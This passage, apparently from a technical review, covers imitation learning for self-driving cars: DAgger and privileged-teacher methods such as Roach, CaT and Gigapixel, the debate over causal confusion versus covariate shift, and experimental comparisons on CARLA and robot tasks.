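In a separate test with five random seeds, the clone averaged 14.6% in the new town and weather, plain DAgger 17.8% and the improved DAgger 27.0%. The improved version also varied less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points against 3.4 for the clone. The last column of the table seems to show no gain from the improved version unless its policies are combined, but five training runs are better evidence than one, and the clone in the table may have been a lucky run.

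It is less clear how much of the gain came from letting the student drive. In one comparison, the researchers instead selected the states in the expert's recordings where the student's error was largest. This raised success from 36% to 51% in the training conditions and from 40% to 54% in new weather, about as much as using braking errors from the student's drives (50% and 57%). The student's drives helped more in the new town, raising success from 18% to 33%, compared with 23% for the expert's states. Part of the benefit came from giving rare situations more weight, which does not require on-policy data. Selecting the states where the student was most uncertain hardly helped, which suggests that the student was often confident when it made dangerous errors.

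In the new town and weather, the clone failed mostly by hitting other vehicles, while the improved policy failed mostly by running out of time. Prakash and colleagues attribute the timeouts to the improved policy waiting properly at red lights and to traffic jams that left little room to drive.

### A better teacher with more to teach

In that new town, even the expert completed fewer than half its trips, so a policy that imitated it perfectly would still have left most trips unfinished. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues built a better teacher, Roach, with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Because Roach learns from reward, it can outperform the autopilot, whereas the teacher in *Learning by Cheating* cloned the autopilot and could not be expected to do better.

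Roach's input is an overhead map similar to the earlier one, with the intended route and the recent positions of other road users added. It outputs a probability distribution over steering and acceleration. Training took ten million simulator steps, or about a week on a machine with one graphics processor.

A standard version of the algorithm got stuck because standing still earned the most reward, so the researchers added a training signal based on how each failed drive ended. If the car had crashed or run a red light, training pushed its actions in the last 100 steps (ten seconds) towards slowing down, and if it had become blocked, towards accelerating. In dense traffic in the new town and weather, Roach completed 83% of trips, and the autopilot that Zhang and colleagues had tuned themselves completed 81%. The autopilot often ran red lights, and its driving score, which penalises such offences,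 was 70, compared with 90 for Roach.

Because Roach is a network, it can give the student more than one correct action per state. It supplies three further kinds of target:

- **Action distribution.** The student learns to match all of Roach's probabilities, with the loss KL(π_T ‖ π_θ), a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A narrow distribution indicates that only one action will do, and a wide one that several would.
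- **Value.** The student predicts the reward Roach expects from the current state onwards, which partly reflects how dangerous the situation is.
- **Features.** The student's internal summary of the scene, a list of 256 numbers, has to match Roach's. Roach's summary does not depend on the weather, so matching it should help the student ignore weather in the camera image.

Zhang and colleagues trained the students for five rounds with the modified DAgger of Prakash and colleagues, using the network of Codevilla and colleagues. They then compared the students in fairly busy traffic in the new town and weather. A student trained on the autopilot completed 31% of trips, and one trained on Roach's single best actions completed 57%. A student trained to match Roach's action distribution completed 74%. This rose to 87% when the student also matched Roach's features and had the navigation command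 added to its input. Roach completed 95%.

These comparisons are informative about teachers and labels but provide very little evidence about on-policy data, because every student went through the same five DAgger rounds. The first step, from 31% to 57%, also calls for some caution because a rendering fault in that version of CARLA produced misleading reflections in puddles, where the autopilot's student often got stuck. Roach's students had much less trouble there, so the comparison partly measures robustness to the fault.

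Feature matching made students worse when their input lacked the navigation command, because Roach's features include information about the intended route that those students could not reproduce.

### Good results without letting the student drive

With richer labels, the student may not need to drive during training. *Coaching a Teachable Student* (Zhang, Huang and Ohn-Bar, 2023) trained both teacher and student entirely on recordings. The student, CaT, achieved a driving score of 58.4 on Longest6, a set of 36 long CARLA routes with dense traffic and pedestrians who cross unexpectedly. LAV, the best earlier system in the comparison, scored 48.4 using a laser scanner as well as cameras.

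CaT's recordings were much more varied than those in the earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues, which each used one town and four kinds of weather. They covered 3,200 short routes in all eight towns, with the weather and daylight reshuffled every five frames (1.25 seconds). The test routes were new but were in the same towns as the training routes. In a separate test on two towns left out of training, CaT scored 66.7, against 57.0 for the next best system.

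Each recorded frame also gave the student many training targets. As in *Learning by Cheating*, the teacher supplied waypoints for every navigation command, of which there were now six. The student converted its three camera images into an overhead layout like the teacher's, which let it match the teacher's features at three layers of the network. The student scored 44.1 without feature matching, coaching or the improved teacher. With the improved teacher but no coaching, it scored 45.2 when matching one layer and 55.6 when matching three.

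Even with perfect information about the scene, the teacher's performance depended heavily on how its map presented that information. On these routes, a teacher with the basic map of *Learning by Cheating* scored only 24.1. Adding past movements and the desired path raised the score to 52.8. Two further layers, one predicting where other vehicles would go in the next 2.5 seconds and one marking objects the car might hit, raised it to 73.3. This teacher scored slightly higher than the hand-written expert it had learnt from (72.0) and well above Roach (60.1).

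Early in training, the researchers used "coaching" on difficult examples, replacing the teacher's target with a blend of the teacher's answer and the student's own. The student's share started at one half and fell to zero by the fifteenth pass through the data. Coaching raised the score from 55.6 to 58.4. Concentrating on difficult examples instead lowered it to 44.9.

That last result seems to contradict Prakash and colleagues, who got better results by selecting states with large errors. The two studies differ in many ways, including the network, the data and the labels. One possible reason for the different results is that giving extra weight to large errors helps when the student has not yet learnt a skill, but not when the answer is too difficult to work out from the camera image.

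CaT shows that a student can drive well in CARLA without on-policy labels, but the study did not test whether adding them would help the same student. CaT left the road at a rate of 0.30 on the benchmark's scale, while its teacher never did. This suggests there was still room for improvement, because drifting off the road is the error on-policy labelling is best suited to correct. However, the version without coaching had a rate of only 0.06, so offline training does not necessarily cause that much drift.

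Zhang, Huang and Ohn-Bar note that offline training suits real vehicles, where letting a partly trained student drive may be unsafe.

### Every car in the scene is a student

By 2026, much faster simulators had made it practical to run far more student drives. Rowe and colleagues built Gigapixel, which draws vehicles as plain boxes, lanes as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres. On one graphics processor, it can simulate and draw 50,000 steps per second, totaled across all cars. At the same image size, it draws about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes in photographic detail.

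Their teacher learnt by self-play, in which copies of one policy controlled all the vehicles and learnt from driving among each other. It was a small network whose input was a list of positions and speeds rather than images. It trained for 25 billion steps in scenes taken from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded driving. The researchers varied the reward between cars, so one policy could drive cautiously or aggressively depending on a setting in its input. The student also received this setting, which indicated the style to copy.

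Training a large image-based network with reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation. In a trial, a small network trained on the teacher's labels reached a given driving score in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than one trained by reinforcement learning from images.

In self-play DAgger, the student controls every car in the scene, whereas in ordinary DAgger for driving it controls one car while the others replay recordings or follow fixed rules. At each labelled moment, the simulator copies the scene, and the teacher briefly drives all the cars in the copy. The paths they take become training labels for the student, which keeps driving in the original scene. Each car therefore yields a label, and the cars encounter situations created by the student's current driving.

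Rowe and colleagues then adapted the student to real camera images. They collected pairs of real images and Gigapixel drawings of the same scenes, froze the part of the network that plans the path, and retrained only the part that processes images. They used a loss meant to make each real image produce the same internal features as the matching drawing. Without this loss, the student's score on HUGSIM fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

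An ablation measures the effect of on-policy data more clearly than the earlier CARLA studies, because it changed only how the student trained in Gigapixel and kept the network and the adaptation to real images fixed. The student scored 18.6 on HUGSIM with behaviour cloning, 30.1 with ordinary DAgger and 33.2 with self-play DAgger. Most of the gain came from training on the student's own states, and a smaller part came from giving the student control of every car. Behaviour cloning also stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while self-play DAgger kept improving.

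The comparison with networks trained to copy human driving was closer. A student that predicts a single path scored 33.2 on HUGSIM, against 20.7 for the same network trained on human recordings. A stronger student that proposes 64 paths and chooses among them scored 38.5, against 35.7 for its human-trained counterpart. On NAVSIM-v2, a test based on recorded scenes, this student scored 50.1 and its counterpart 48.3, but the counterpart reached 54.7 when the researchers added simulated recovery data to its training.

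On HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other cars behave most aggressively, the human-trained version of the stronger network did better (32.5 against 21.6). Rowe and colleagues found that it tended to drive fast and so outran cars trying to hit it, while their student yielded and often got stuck. In collisions, the human-trained policy was travelling at 5.3 metres per second on average and the student at 2.0.

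These tests all took place in simulation or on recorded scenes. Gigapixel's boxes also leave out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting, so the student cannot learn how to respond to them from its drives. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths whatever the cars do. Like all privileged teachers, this one may base its answer on a vehicle that the student's camera cannot see.

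### A student with built-in constraints

A student normally inherits its teacher's faults. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, tried to avoid this by building rules into the student that the teacher lacked. Their teacher was again a network trained by reinforcement learning in self-play. For the student, they kept most of this network but replaced its last part, which chooses the action, with an optimising controller.

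The method is called model predictive control. Ten times a second, the controller uses a simple model of the car's motion to plan the next second in ten steps, carries out the first action and plans again. The plan minimises a cost, which in simplified form is

$$\sum_{k} \kappa_k \left[\tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_k - \bar\tau_k)^\top \mathrm{diag}(q_k)(\tau_k - \bar\tau_k) + v_k\right]$$

Here τ_k is the car's planned state and controls at step *k*, and τ̄_k is the target for them. The weights *q*_k set how much each part of the target matters, and κ_k sets how much the step matters. The network supplies the targets and both sets of weights. The term *v*_k measures how much the plan violates the constraints that the car stay between the road edges and outside an ellipse drawn around each of the four nearest road users. Because the controller is differentiable, the error in the final action can be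 backpropagated through it to adjust the network.

The students trained with DAgger, taking over more and more of the cars from the teacher until they drove them all. Hartmann and Naghizadeh repeated this with nine random seeds for a small teacher and a large one, and added the collision rate to the rate of leaving the road.

The constrained student trained by the small teacher had a failure rate of 0.180 on CARLA maps, against the teacher's 0.245. Their rates were level on nuPlan scenes, and the student failed less often on scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset (0.261 against 0.298), which neither had trained on. The large teacher failed much less often than the small one. Its student matched it on CARLA (0.053 against 0.052) and failed less often on nuPlan (0.035 against 0.039) and Waymo (0.046 against 0.059). The students reached about as many goals as their teachers, so they did not avoid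 accidents just by driving less.

Students with an ordinary network output instead of the controller did not show the same gain on the Waymo scenes. The one trained by the large teacher had the same failure rate as its teacher, 0.059. The improvement therefore seems to come from the constraints, which add information about the road that is missing from the teacher's labels. All the students trained with DAgger, so the experiments do not show how much it contributed.

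Training the large policy this way took two to three hours, on top of 11.4 hours for the teacher. Training the small policy took longer than the hour needed to train its teacher, because solving the planning problem makes each label take eight to ten times as long to compute.

The controller can break the constraints for a penalty, since sometimes no plan satisfies them all, so they are not guarantees. It also assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and direction, and its ellipses only roughly cover cars crossing at an angle. The student in these experiments had no camera and received the same exact positions and map data as its teacher, which made the teacher much easier to copy than it would be for a camera-based student. With a camera, the constraints would also be only as reliable as the system that detects the road edges and other vehicles.

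## Is causal confusion anything more than covariate shift?

DAgger's guarantee concerns covariate shift. It limits how much a learner's performance suffers from errors in the states it reaches itself, and it does not involve causes. A policy that brakes only when its own brake light is on seems to have a different fault, because its braking depends on the wrong cue even in the states the expert recorded. If the fault is different, expert labels might not fix it.

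De Haan and colleagues, who described the brake-light example, argue that cloned policies fail because they misidentify the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reply in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the failure is "simply another manifestation of covariate shift".

### Which inputs cause the action

At time *t*, the policy observes a state *X*ᵗ made up of *n* variables, such as the distance to a pedestrian and whether the brake light is on, and the expert takes an action *A*ᵗ. The variables that influence the action are its causes, and the rest are nuisance variables. De Haan and colleagues draw this as a causal graph, with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly influences. Each cause in *X*ᵗ has an arrow to *A*ᵗ, and the previous state and action, written together as *Z*ᵗ = [*X*ᵗ⁻¹, *A*ᵗ⁻¹], have arrows to the variables in *X*ᵗ.

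Suppose a driver is braking for a pedestrian. The driver was already braking a moment ago, so the brake light is on now. The pedestrian was in the road a moment ago and is still there, so the driver keeps braking. The light does not cause the action, but the two occur together because both depend on *Z*ᵗ. De Haan and colleagues call *Z*ᵗ a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two things correlate. They say causal confusion, or "causal misidentification", occurs when cloned policies fail because they misidentify the causes of the expert's actions.

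Interventions can separate causes from nuisance variables. An intervention, written do(*X*), sets *X* from outside instead of waiting for it to occur, which removes all arrows into *X* in the graph. For example, the driver in the recordings is nearly always braking when the brake light is on. But if a technician connects the light to a switch and turns it on while the road is empty, the driver carries on as before. The recordings give *p*(*A* | *X*), the expert's actions in states that happened to occur, while the switch gives *p*(*A* | do(*X*)).

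When the learner drives, it changes which states occur and which variables occur together. De Haan and colleagues model any such change as an intervention on *X*, so a policy that reproduces *p*(*A* | do(*X*)) will still choose the expert's actions. They then prove that this requires the correct graph. If *G*\* is the expert's graph and *Ĝ* the learner's,

$$p_{G^*}(A \mid do(X)) = p_{\hat G}(A \mid do(X)) \;\text{ for all } X, A \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat G = G^*.$$

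The proof uses interventions that remove the arrows into *X*, after which a variable can affect the action only through its own arrow. If the learner and the expert respond in the same way to every intervention, the same variables must affect both, so their graphs have the same arrows. The proof assumes "faithfulness", which means that the graph shows every independence in the data. This rules out, for example, two influences that exactly cancel.

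The condition "for all *X*" covers every combination of variables that the technician could set up, including combinations that no drive would produce. The theorem therefore shows that a policy must rely on the right causes to match the expert everywhere, but it doesn't show that the policy must do so to drive well in the states it will meet.

Recordings alone may not be enough to identify the graph. The standard test checks whether a variable still carries information about the action once *Z*ᵗ is known. But if the previous state and action fully determine the current state, no variable can add information. De Haan and colleagues tried the test on MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with the previous action added to the input. The two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable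 carried 0.65. Once *Z*ᵗ was known, all three fell below 0.03 bits, so none of them would have counted as a cause under the test.

De Haan and colleagues therefore use new drives to find the graph. They train one network that can drive with any subset of its input variables masked, and each subset represents a possible graph. With 30 variables there are more than a billion subsets, so they learn a score for each variable instead of testing every subset. They let a mixture of these policies drive, select the states where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert for the correct action there. They then choose the subset that best predicts the expert's answers. If no expert is available, they compare the total reward the policies earn.

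The technician set a variable by hand, which this procedure never does. It queries the expert only in states that the policies reached by driving, as DAgger does, but it uses the labels to help choose the policy's inputs. That should take fewer labels than retraining the whole policy.

### If the learner can see the confounder

Spencer and colleagues, some of whom worked at the self-driving company Aurora Innovation, object to the word "confounder". The previous state and action are not hidden, and in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues they could find no variable that was. They use the definition from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, under which a state *s* and an action *a* are unconfounded if

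$$P(a_t \mid do(s_t)) = P(a_t \mid s_t),$$

that is, if the expert acts the same way in a state that someone has set up as in the same state when it arises naturally. If this holds, and the recordings are unlimited and cover every state, cloning recovers the expert's policy.

In the brake-light example, some recorded frames show a pedestrian who has just stepped out while the light is still off, and the driver brakes in those frames. Given enough of them, a sufficiently flexible network would learn to brake for the pedestrian whether or not the light is on. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to limited data, a restricted class of policies, or both. The clone's average error is small, but its errors are concentrated at the moments when the driver changes action, which is how copycat behaviour starts.

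Part of the disagreement is about what the equation applies to. The equality fails for the brake light alone, because seeing the light on predicts braking but switching it on does not cause braking. It holds for the whole state, because that includes the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues' graph also implies this if every cause of the action is in *X*. Both groups describe the brake light correctly, but they use "confounder" differently. De Haan and colleagues mean a common cause of the action and a nuisance variable, whereas Spencer and colleagues mean something that would still bias the prediction after the learner had taken the whole state into account.

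The equality also does not apply to states missing from the recordings, where *P*(*a* | *s*) is undefined. Spencer and colleagues rule this case out by requiring that the data include every state. They also concede that a confounder the learner cannot see would cause poor driving even with unlimited data. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that recordings can become useless for imitation if the distribution of such a confounder differs between the recordings and deployment.

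### Counting frames

An example with invented numbers shows how on-policy labels can cure copycat behaviour. Suppose a simple policy can follow one of two rules, "repeat the last action" or "look at the road". In 1,000 recorded frames, repeating matches the expert's action in 990, because the expert rarely changes its action. Looking at the road matches it in 970, because the policy sometimes misreads the image. Cloning selects the rule with fewer errors, so the policy learns to repeat.

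The policy then drives for 1,000 frames. It waits at a red light, and when the light turns green after 500 frames, it keeps braking because its last action was to brake. The expert labels the first 500 frames "brake" and the other 500 "throttle". Repeating the last action is now right in only 500 frames, while choosing an action by looking at the road is still right in 970.

| Rule | Right in 1,000 recorded frames | Right in 1,000 of the learner's frames | Total |
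|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last action | 990 | 500 | 1,490 |
| Look at the road | 970 | 970 | 1,940 |

When trained on all 2,000 frames, the policy relies on the road. At these error rates, 43 frames of the learner's driving would be enough to cause that switch.

Later rounds should not return the policy to repeating its last action. Once the policy looks at the road, its last action is again a good guide to the next one, but that action is wrong in 3% of frames. Repeating it copies those errors and also misses the expert's own changes of action. If the errors are independent, repeating is wrong in about 4% of the new frames, compared with 3% for looking at the road.

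Both accounts explain this result, and both rely on the same extra data. De Haan and colleagues would say that the learner's driving broke the correlation between the last action and the traffic light, much as the technician's switch broke the one between the brake light and the pedestrian. Spencer and colleagues would say that the recordings contained too few frames with a green light and a braking car, and that the learner's driving supplied them.

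The example also assumes that the policy must use one rule for all frames. A more flexible network could learn to repeat the last action except when the light has just changed. But these 1,000 frames contain only ten changes, which may be too few for it to learn that exception.

### When cloning needs a live expert

If covariate shift is the whole problem, the need for new labels depends on how far the learner's states differ from the expert's. Spencer and colleagues measure this with a density ratio. Let ρ_π̂(*s*) be how often the learner visits state *s* and ρ_π\*(*s*) how often the expert does. The number *C* is an upper limit on the ratio between them:

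$$\frac{\rho_{\hat\pi}(s)}{\rho_{\pi^*}(s)} \le C \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

If the learner reaches a state that the expert never visits, *C* is infinite. Whether *C* is finite and whether the expert is realizable together define three regimes.

In the easy regime, the expert is realizable, so with enough data the error rate ε can fall to zero and cloning recovers the expert. The advice is to collect more recordings and use a more flexible network, neither of which requires a live expert.

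In the hard regime, the learner's policy class does not contain the expert's policy, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Over a drive of *T* steps, the cloned policy's total loss can then exceed the expert's by an amount on the order of *T*²ε. Recordings contain no information about how to recover in those states, so someone has to supply labels for them.

The "Goldilocks" regime lies between these two. The learner still cannot copy the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so *C* is finite. If *u* again limits the cost of one wrong action, the clone satisfies

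$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon).$$

With the earlier figures of *T* = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and *u* = 5, a ratio of *C* = 10 bounds the excess cost at 50. At *C* = 200, the bound reaches 1,000, which is no better than the general bound for cloning.

Spencer and colleagues argue that the Goldilocks regime does not require a live expert. Their method, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), uses the original recordings and a simulator. The learner drives in the simulator to show which states it visits, but nobody labels them. ALICE instead gives more weight to recorded frames from states that the learner visits often. In its simplest version, it multiplies the loss on each frame by an estimate of the density ratio. If γ bounds the average error of this estimate and ε is now the weighted error, then

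$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + Tu(\epsilon + \gamma).$$

The factor *C* has gone, and with a perfect estimate of the ratio, the bound has the same form as DAgger's.

Reweighting also works in the frame count, where it changes the choice from repeating to looking at the road without any new labels. Suppose the ten recorded frames in which repeating fails all show a light that has just turned green while the car is still braking. This situation makes up 1% of the recordings but 50% of the learner's drive, so each of the ten frames gets a weight of 50. Repeating then has a weighted error of 500, the same as on the learner's own frames. Looking at the road has a weighted error of about 15, if none of its errors fall in those ten frames.

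The weights depend on where the policy drives, and the policy depends on the weights, so ALICE has to alternate between driving and retraining, as DAgger does. The estimated ratios can also become unreasonably large, so Spencer and colleagues often have to dampen them. If the recordings have no frames with the car half a metre off centre, reweighting cannot supply them. Adding steering noise during recording would help by producing such frames.

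The table gives Spencer and colleagues' summary of how the excess cost grows in each regime when every disagreement with the expert has a cost of 1. "Minimum" means the error of the best possible policy.

| Regime | Cloning | ALICE | DAgger | Live expert needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | minimum | minimum | minimum | No |
| Goldilocks | *TC*ε | *T*ε | *T*ε | No, if a simulator is available |
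| Hard | *T*²ε | *T*²ε | *T*ε | Yes |

Recoverability limits what any of these methods can do. In an example where the task itself sets the costs and a mistake takes *k* steps to correct, DAgger's excess cost is on the order of *kT*ε, while the excess cost of cloning and ALICE can be on the order of *T*²ε.

Spencer and colleagues suspect that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice, but this is speculation. Cloning did so well on the benchmarks they tried that ALICE had almost no room to improve on it. No one can check beforehand whether a camera-based network can reproduce a human driver exactly, so it is also hard to know which regime a driving task belongs to.

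Reweighting has a further limit, which supports Spencer and colleagues' view of what goes wrong. It cannot change a policy that is free to choose the best answer for each observation separately, if the data include every observation. Such a policy minimises the loss at each observation, so it also minimises any weighted average of those losses. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) prove this in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* to show that reweighting cannot remove the bias from a hidden confounder. They do not discuss ALICE's simplest loss, but the same reasoning applies to it. Reweighting helped in the frame count because the policy had to use the same rule for every observation.

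### How much of the dispute is about words

The two sides' disagreement about copycat behaviour is mostly over names. Tagor and colleagues treat the copycat problem and what Spencer and colleagues call "feedback-driven covariate shift" as variations of the same problem. Both sides would expect expert labels on the learner's own driving to help a car that stays stopped because it was already stopped.

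They differ more about what to do with the misleading input. If the last action is a nuisance variable, the natural remedy is to find and remove it. Spencer and colleagues point out that a policy often needs to know its past actions to behave smoothly. Speed is just as hard to leave out, as the inertia problem showed. Spencer and colleagues would keep such inputs and correct the distribution of the training data instead.

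The two accounts also lead to methods that need different data. De Haan and colleagues' method needs either expert answers or a measure of how well each policy drove. ALICE needs neither, but it needs a simulator and recordings that cover the learner's states. The difference matters considerably for a company that has a large archive of human driving but no practical way to ask the drivers more questions.

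The easy regime suggests an even simpler remedy, recording more driving. But the inertia problem grew worse with more hours of expert driving, which is a reason not to rely on this remedy. A large dataset is therefore not enough to put a policy in the easy regime. This does not refute Spencer and colleagues, because the network may not have been able to copy the expert exactly.

### A post-box beside every stop line

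On-policy labels changed the choice of frame count because the misleading input was the policy's own last action. When the policy drove, it took actions the expert would not have taken, so the correlation no longer held. Many other correlations do not depend on the car's actions.

Suppose every stop line in a training town has a red post-box beside it, and there are no other post-boxes. The expert stops for the line, but a policy could learn to stop for the post-box, perhaps because a red box is easier to see than worn paint. When this policy drives, every line it reaches still has a post-box, so the expert's "brake" labels fit both rules equally well. If each rule is right in 97% of the recorded frames, each will also be right in about 97% of the learner's frames, even after 20 rounds of DAgger.

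Neither de Haan and colleagues nor Spencer and colleagues discuss such a landmark, so this is an inference, but readers can check it against both arguments.

The policy has the wrong causal graph by de Haan and colleagues' account. If someone intervened by moving the post-box 20 metres back, the expert would still stop at the line, but the policy would stop at the box. Their published method could not detect this difference, because a version of the policy that sees only the line and a version that sees only the post-box would choose the same actions in every state they reached. The expert's answers would fit both, and both would earn the same reward. The method tests policies only in situations they can bring about by driving, whereas the theorem concerns every possible intervention.

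Their definition also refers to policies that fail, and this one does not fail in the training town. It can satisfy DAgger's guarantee, because it rarely disagrees with the expert in the states it reaches. The problem appears only when the car drives in a town without post-boxes.

In Spencer and colleagues' account, there is no covariate shift to correct while the car stays in the training town. The learner sees lines and post-boxes together just as often as the expert did, so the density ratios are close to 1 and ALICE leaves the weights almost unchanged. But the recordings fail the condition that they cover every state, because they contain no line without a post-box. Such states do occur in the new town, where *C* becomes infinite, which is the hard regime. Spencer and colleagues prescribe querying an expert in that regime, but the queries help only if the learner drives in the new town.

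The landmark fits both accounts, so the dispute could still be called one about words. But "covariate shift" covers two situations with different remedies. In the frame-count example, the policy's own driving caused the shift, so letting it drive supplied the missing states. In the post-box example, the shift comes from a change of town, which the policy can't produce by driving in the old one.

A useful test for any suspicious correlation is therefore whether the car's actions can break it. They can change its last action, speed, dashboard lights and position in the lane, but not where a post-box stands or what colour the buildings are. Even so, they can sometimes break a correlation that involves a fixed object. A car that drifts towards the wrong side of the road, for example, might see a post-box from an angle that hides the line, and the expert's label there would favour one rule over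 the other.

Most real landmarks are also less reliable than the post-box. If one line in a hundred had no post-box, the recordings would already contain some evidence against the shortcut. On-policy driving would add more such frames, but mainly as often as the car happened to pass a line without one. The same applies to a policy that sets off when oncoming traffic starts to move, instead of waiting for its own green light, because the junctions where these two cues differ are on the road whether the expert or the policy is driving. Selecting the frames where the policy and the expert disagree, as some versions of DAgger do, would make better use of these frames.

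When the correlation is perfect, the training data need different scenes. One approach is to record driving in several environments and look for what stays the same. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a method by Bica and colleagues that splits each observation into features shared by all environments and features specific to one. The policy uses only the shared features, because the misleading correlations are supposed to end up in the others. The method also has a training term that discourages the policy from moving into states the expert rarely visited, so it treats the two kinds of shift separately. It would still fail if every training environment had post-boxes beside its stop lines.

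A simulator allows a more direct solution because engineers can delete the post-box, provided they already suspect that the policy relies on it. Deleting it is a real intervention in de Haan and colleagues' sense, and a privileged teacher that reads the position of the line from the map still gives the same label. If the simulator removes the box from 100 frames in which the car should be stopping, the post-box rule gets all 100 wrong.

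## Has expert labelling removed causal confusion in experiments?

On-policy labels should weaken a shortcut that depends on the learner's own actions, such as repeating the last one. Two studies tested this by comparing DAgger with behavioural cloning on policies that could see or infer their previous action. In both, DAgger recovered much of the lost performance on most tasks once the expert had answered enough queries. Neither study made this comparison on realistic driving, where there is much less evidence.

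### A previous action hidden among the inputs

De Haan and colleagues deliberately built the shortcut into five tasks: MountainCar, a one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One learner received the previous action as an extra input, without being told which input it was. Another received random noise in its place or, in the games, the unaltered screen. The first learner got a lower reward, and since both had the same network and demonstrations, the extra input had to be the cause.

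To remedy this, the researchers train one network under many masks, each hiding some of the inputs, and use the expert's answers to choose which mask to keep. The policy is π_G(*X*) = *f*([*X* ⊙ *G*, *G*]), where *X* is the list of inputs, *G* is a list of ones and zeros that keeps or hides each input, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. They query the expert where these policies disagree most, measured as the average KL divergence between each policy's action probabilities and those of the whole mixture.

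If a car is still braking at a green light, the network might output "brake" with a mask that keeps the last action and "throttle" with a mask that hides it. A single expert answer of "throttle" counts against the first mask, without retraining the network.

On MountainCar and Hopper, this procedure identified the true causes after a few queries. It closed part of the gap between the two learners and earned more reward than DAgger did with the same number of queries.

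With more labels, DAgger eventually earned about as much reward as a clone that had never seen the previous action, even though DAgger's learner still received it. According to the main text, this took hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The appendix mentions only "hundreds of samples", so the Hopper figure is uncertain. An automated teacher giving ten labels a second could supply even 30,000 in 50 minutes.

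This is the most direct evidence that expert labelling can remove the damage done by a misleading input, though it is weaker evidence that the learner stopped using that input. De Haan and colleagues checked which inputs their own method had kept, but they judged DAgger by reward. A policy could earn the same reward by learning enough exceptions to the rule "repeat the last action" while still following it elsewhere.

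Another baseline, GAIL, needed no new labels. The learner acts in the environment and trains until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's recordings. GAIL's learning curves with and without the previous action as an input did not differ significantly, though on Hopper it needed about 1,500 episodes. This favours the view that the mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's causes the problem, because GAIL reduces that mismatch without identifying any causes.

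### Where the targeted queries failed

On the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues found their expert queries ineffective, they think because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward. In Pong, for example, many moves hardly matter while the ball is far away, so a masked policy can match the expert on most of them and still miss the ball. Choosing the mask by the reward the policy earned worked much better. On Pong and UpNDown, this did as well as a clone trained on the same kind of compressed image without the previous action shown on screen. The researchers report no DAgger results for these games, so the failure concerns their method of choosing inputs, not on-policy labelling in general.

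The method also needs inputs that each describe one thing. For the games, the researchers first trained a network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers that were meant to vary independently. On MountainCar, they removed this separation by mixing the three inputs with a fixed rotation, so that every number contained some information about the previous action. After 20 expert queries, the score was −165 with mixed inputs, compared with −140 with separate ones, where the driver loses a point for each step. Camera images are mixed in the same way, since no single pixel represents the car's speed or the colour of the traffic light. DAgger does not need separate variables, which makes it easier to apply to driving even if it uses more labels.

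### Was the clone just badly trained?

Spencer and colleagues question whether these tasks show a problem that needs expert correction. They repeated experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and report reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different model classes. With 25 expert demonstrations and seven random seeds, plain cloning scored −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper against 3,554. On both tasks, the clone's average was within about one or two standard deviations of the expert's.

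Those figures come from the ordinary inputs, without the previous action, so they are not a direct test of de Haan and colleagues' claim. Their learner without the previous action also approached the expert's performance as the data grew. Spencer and colleagues' appendix has more relevant results, from seven tasks where they added the previous action to the inputs.

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
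|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

Adding the previous action as an input did no harm on MountainCar, which supports the objection on one of the five tasks de Haan and colleagues used. The appendix has no such result for Hopper or the Atari games. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the extra input lowered the average score by 17% and more than doubled the spread between runs. Scores on Ant also fell, but they varied so much that the difference means little.

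The two sets of results are compatible. De Haan and colleagues found that learners whose input included the previous action sometimes caught up when they had many more demonstrations, and Spencer and colleagues may have given the MountainCar learner enough demonstrations. In that case, better training on recordings can sometimes replace the expert's answers, though the Walker2d result is a reason not to rely on this.

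### Robots that copy themselves

Wen and colleagues made the shortcut less artificial. They hid the velocities of six simulated robots, so a learner needed two successive observations to infer them. The learner could also infer the previous action from those two observations. The expert still had access to the full state. DAgger was allowed 100 or 1,000 expert queries, except on Humanoid, the hardest robot to control, where it was allowed 100,000 or 500,000. The table gives average rewards over five training runs.

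| Task | Clone, one observation | Clone, two observations | DAgger, fewer queries | DAgger, more queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,090 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 978 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 688 | 812 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −52 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 701 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,080 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

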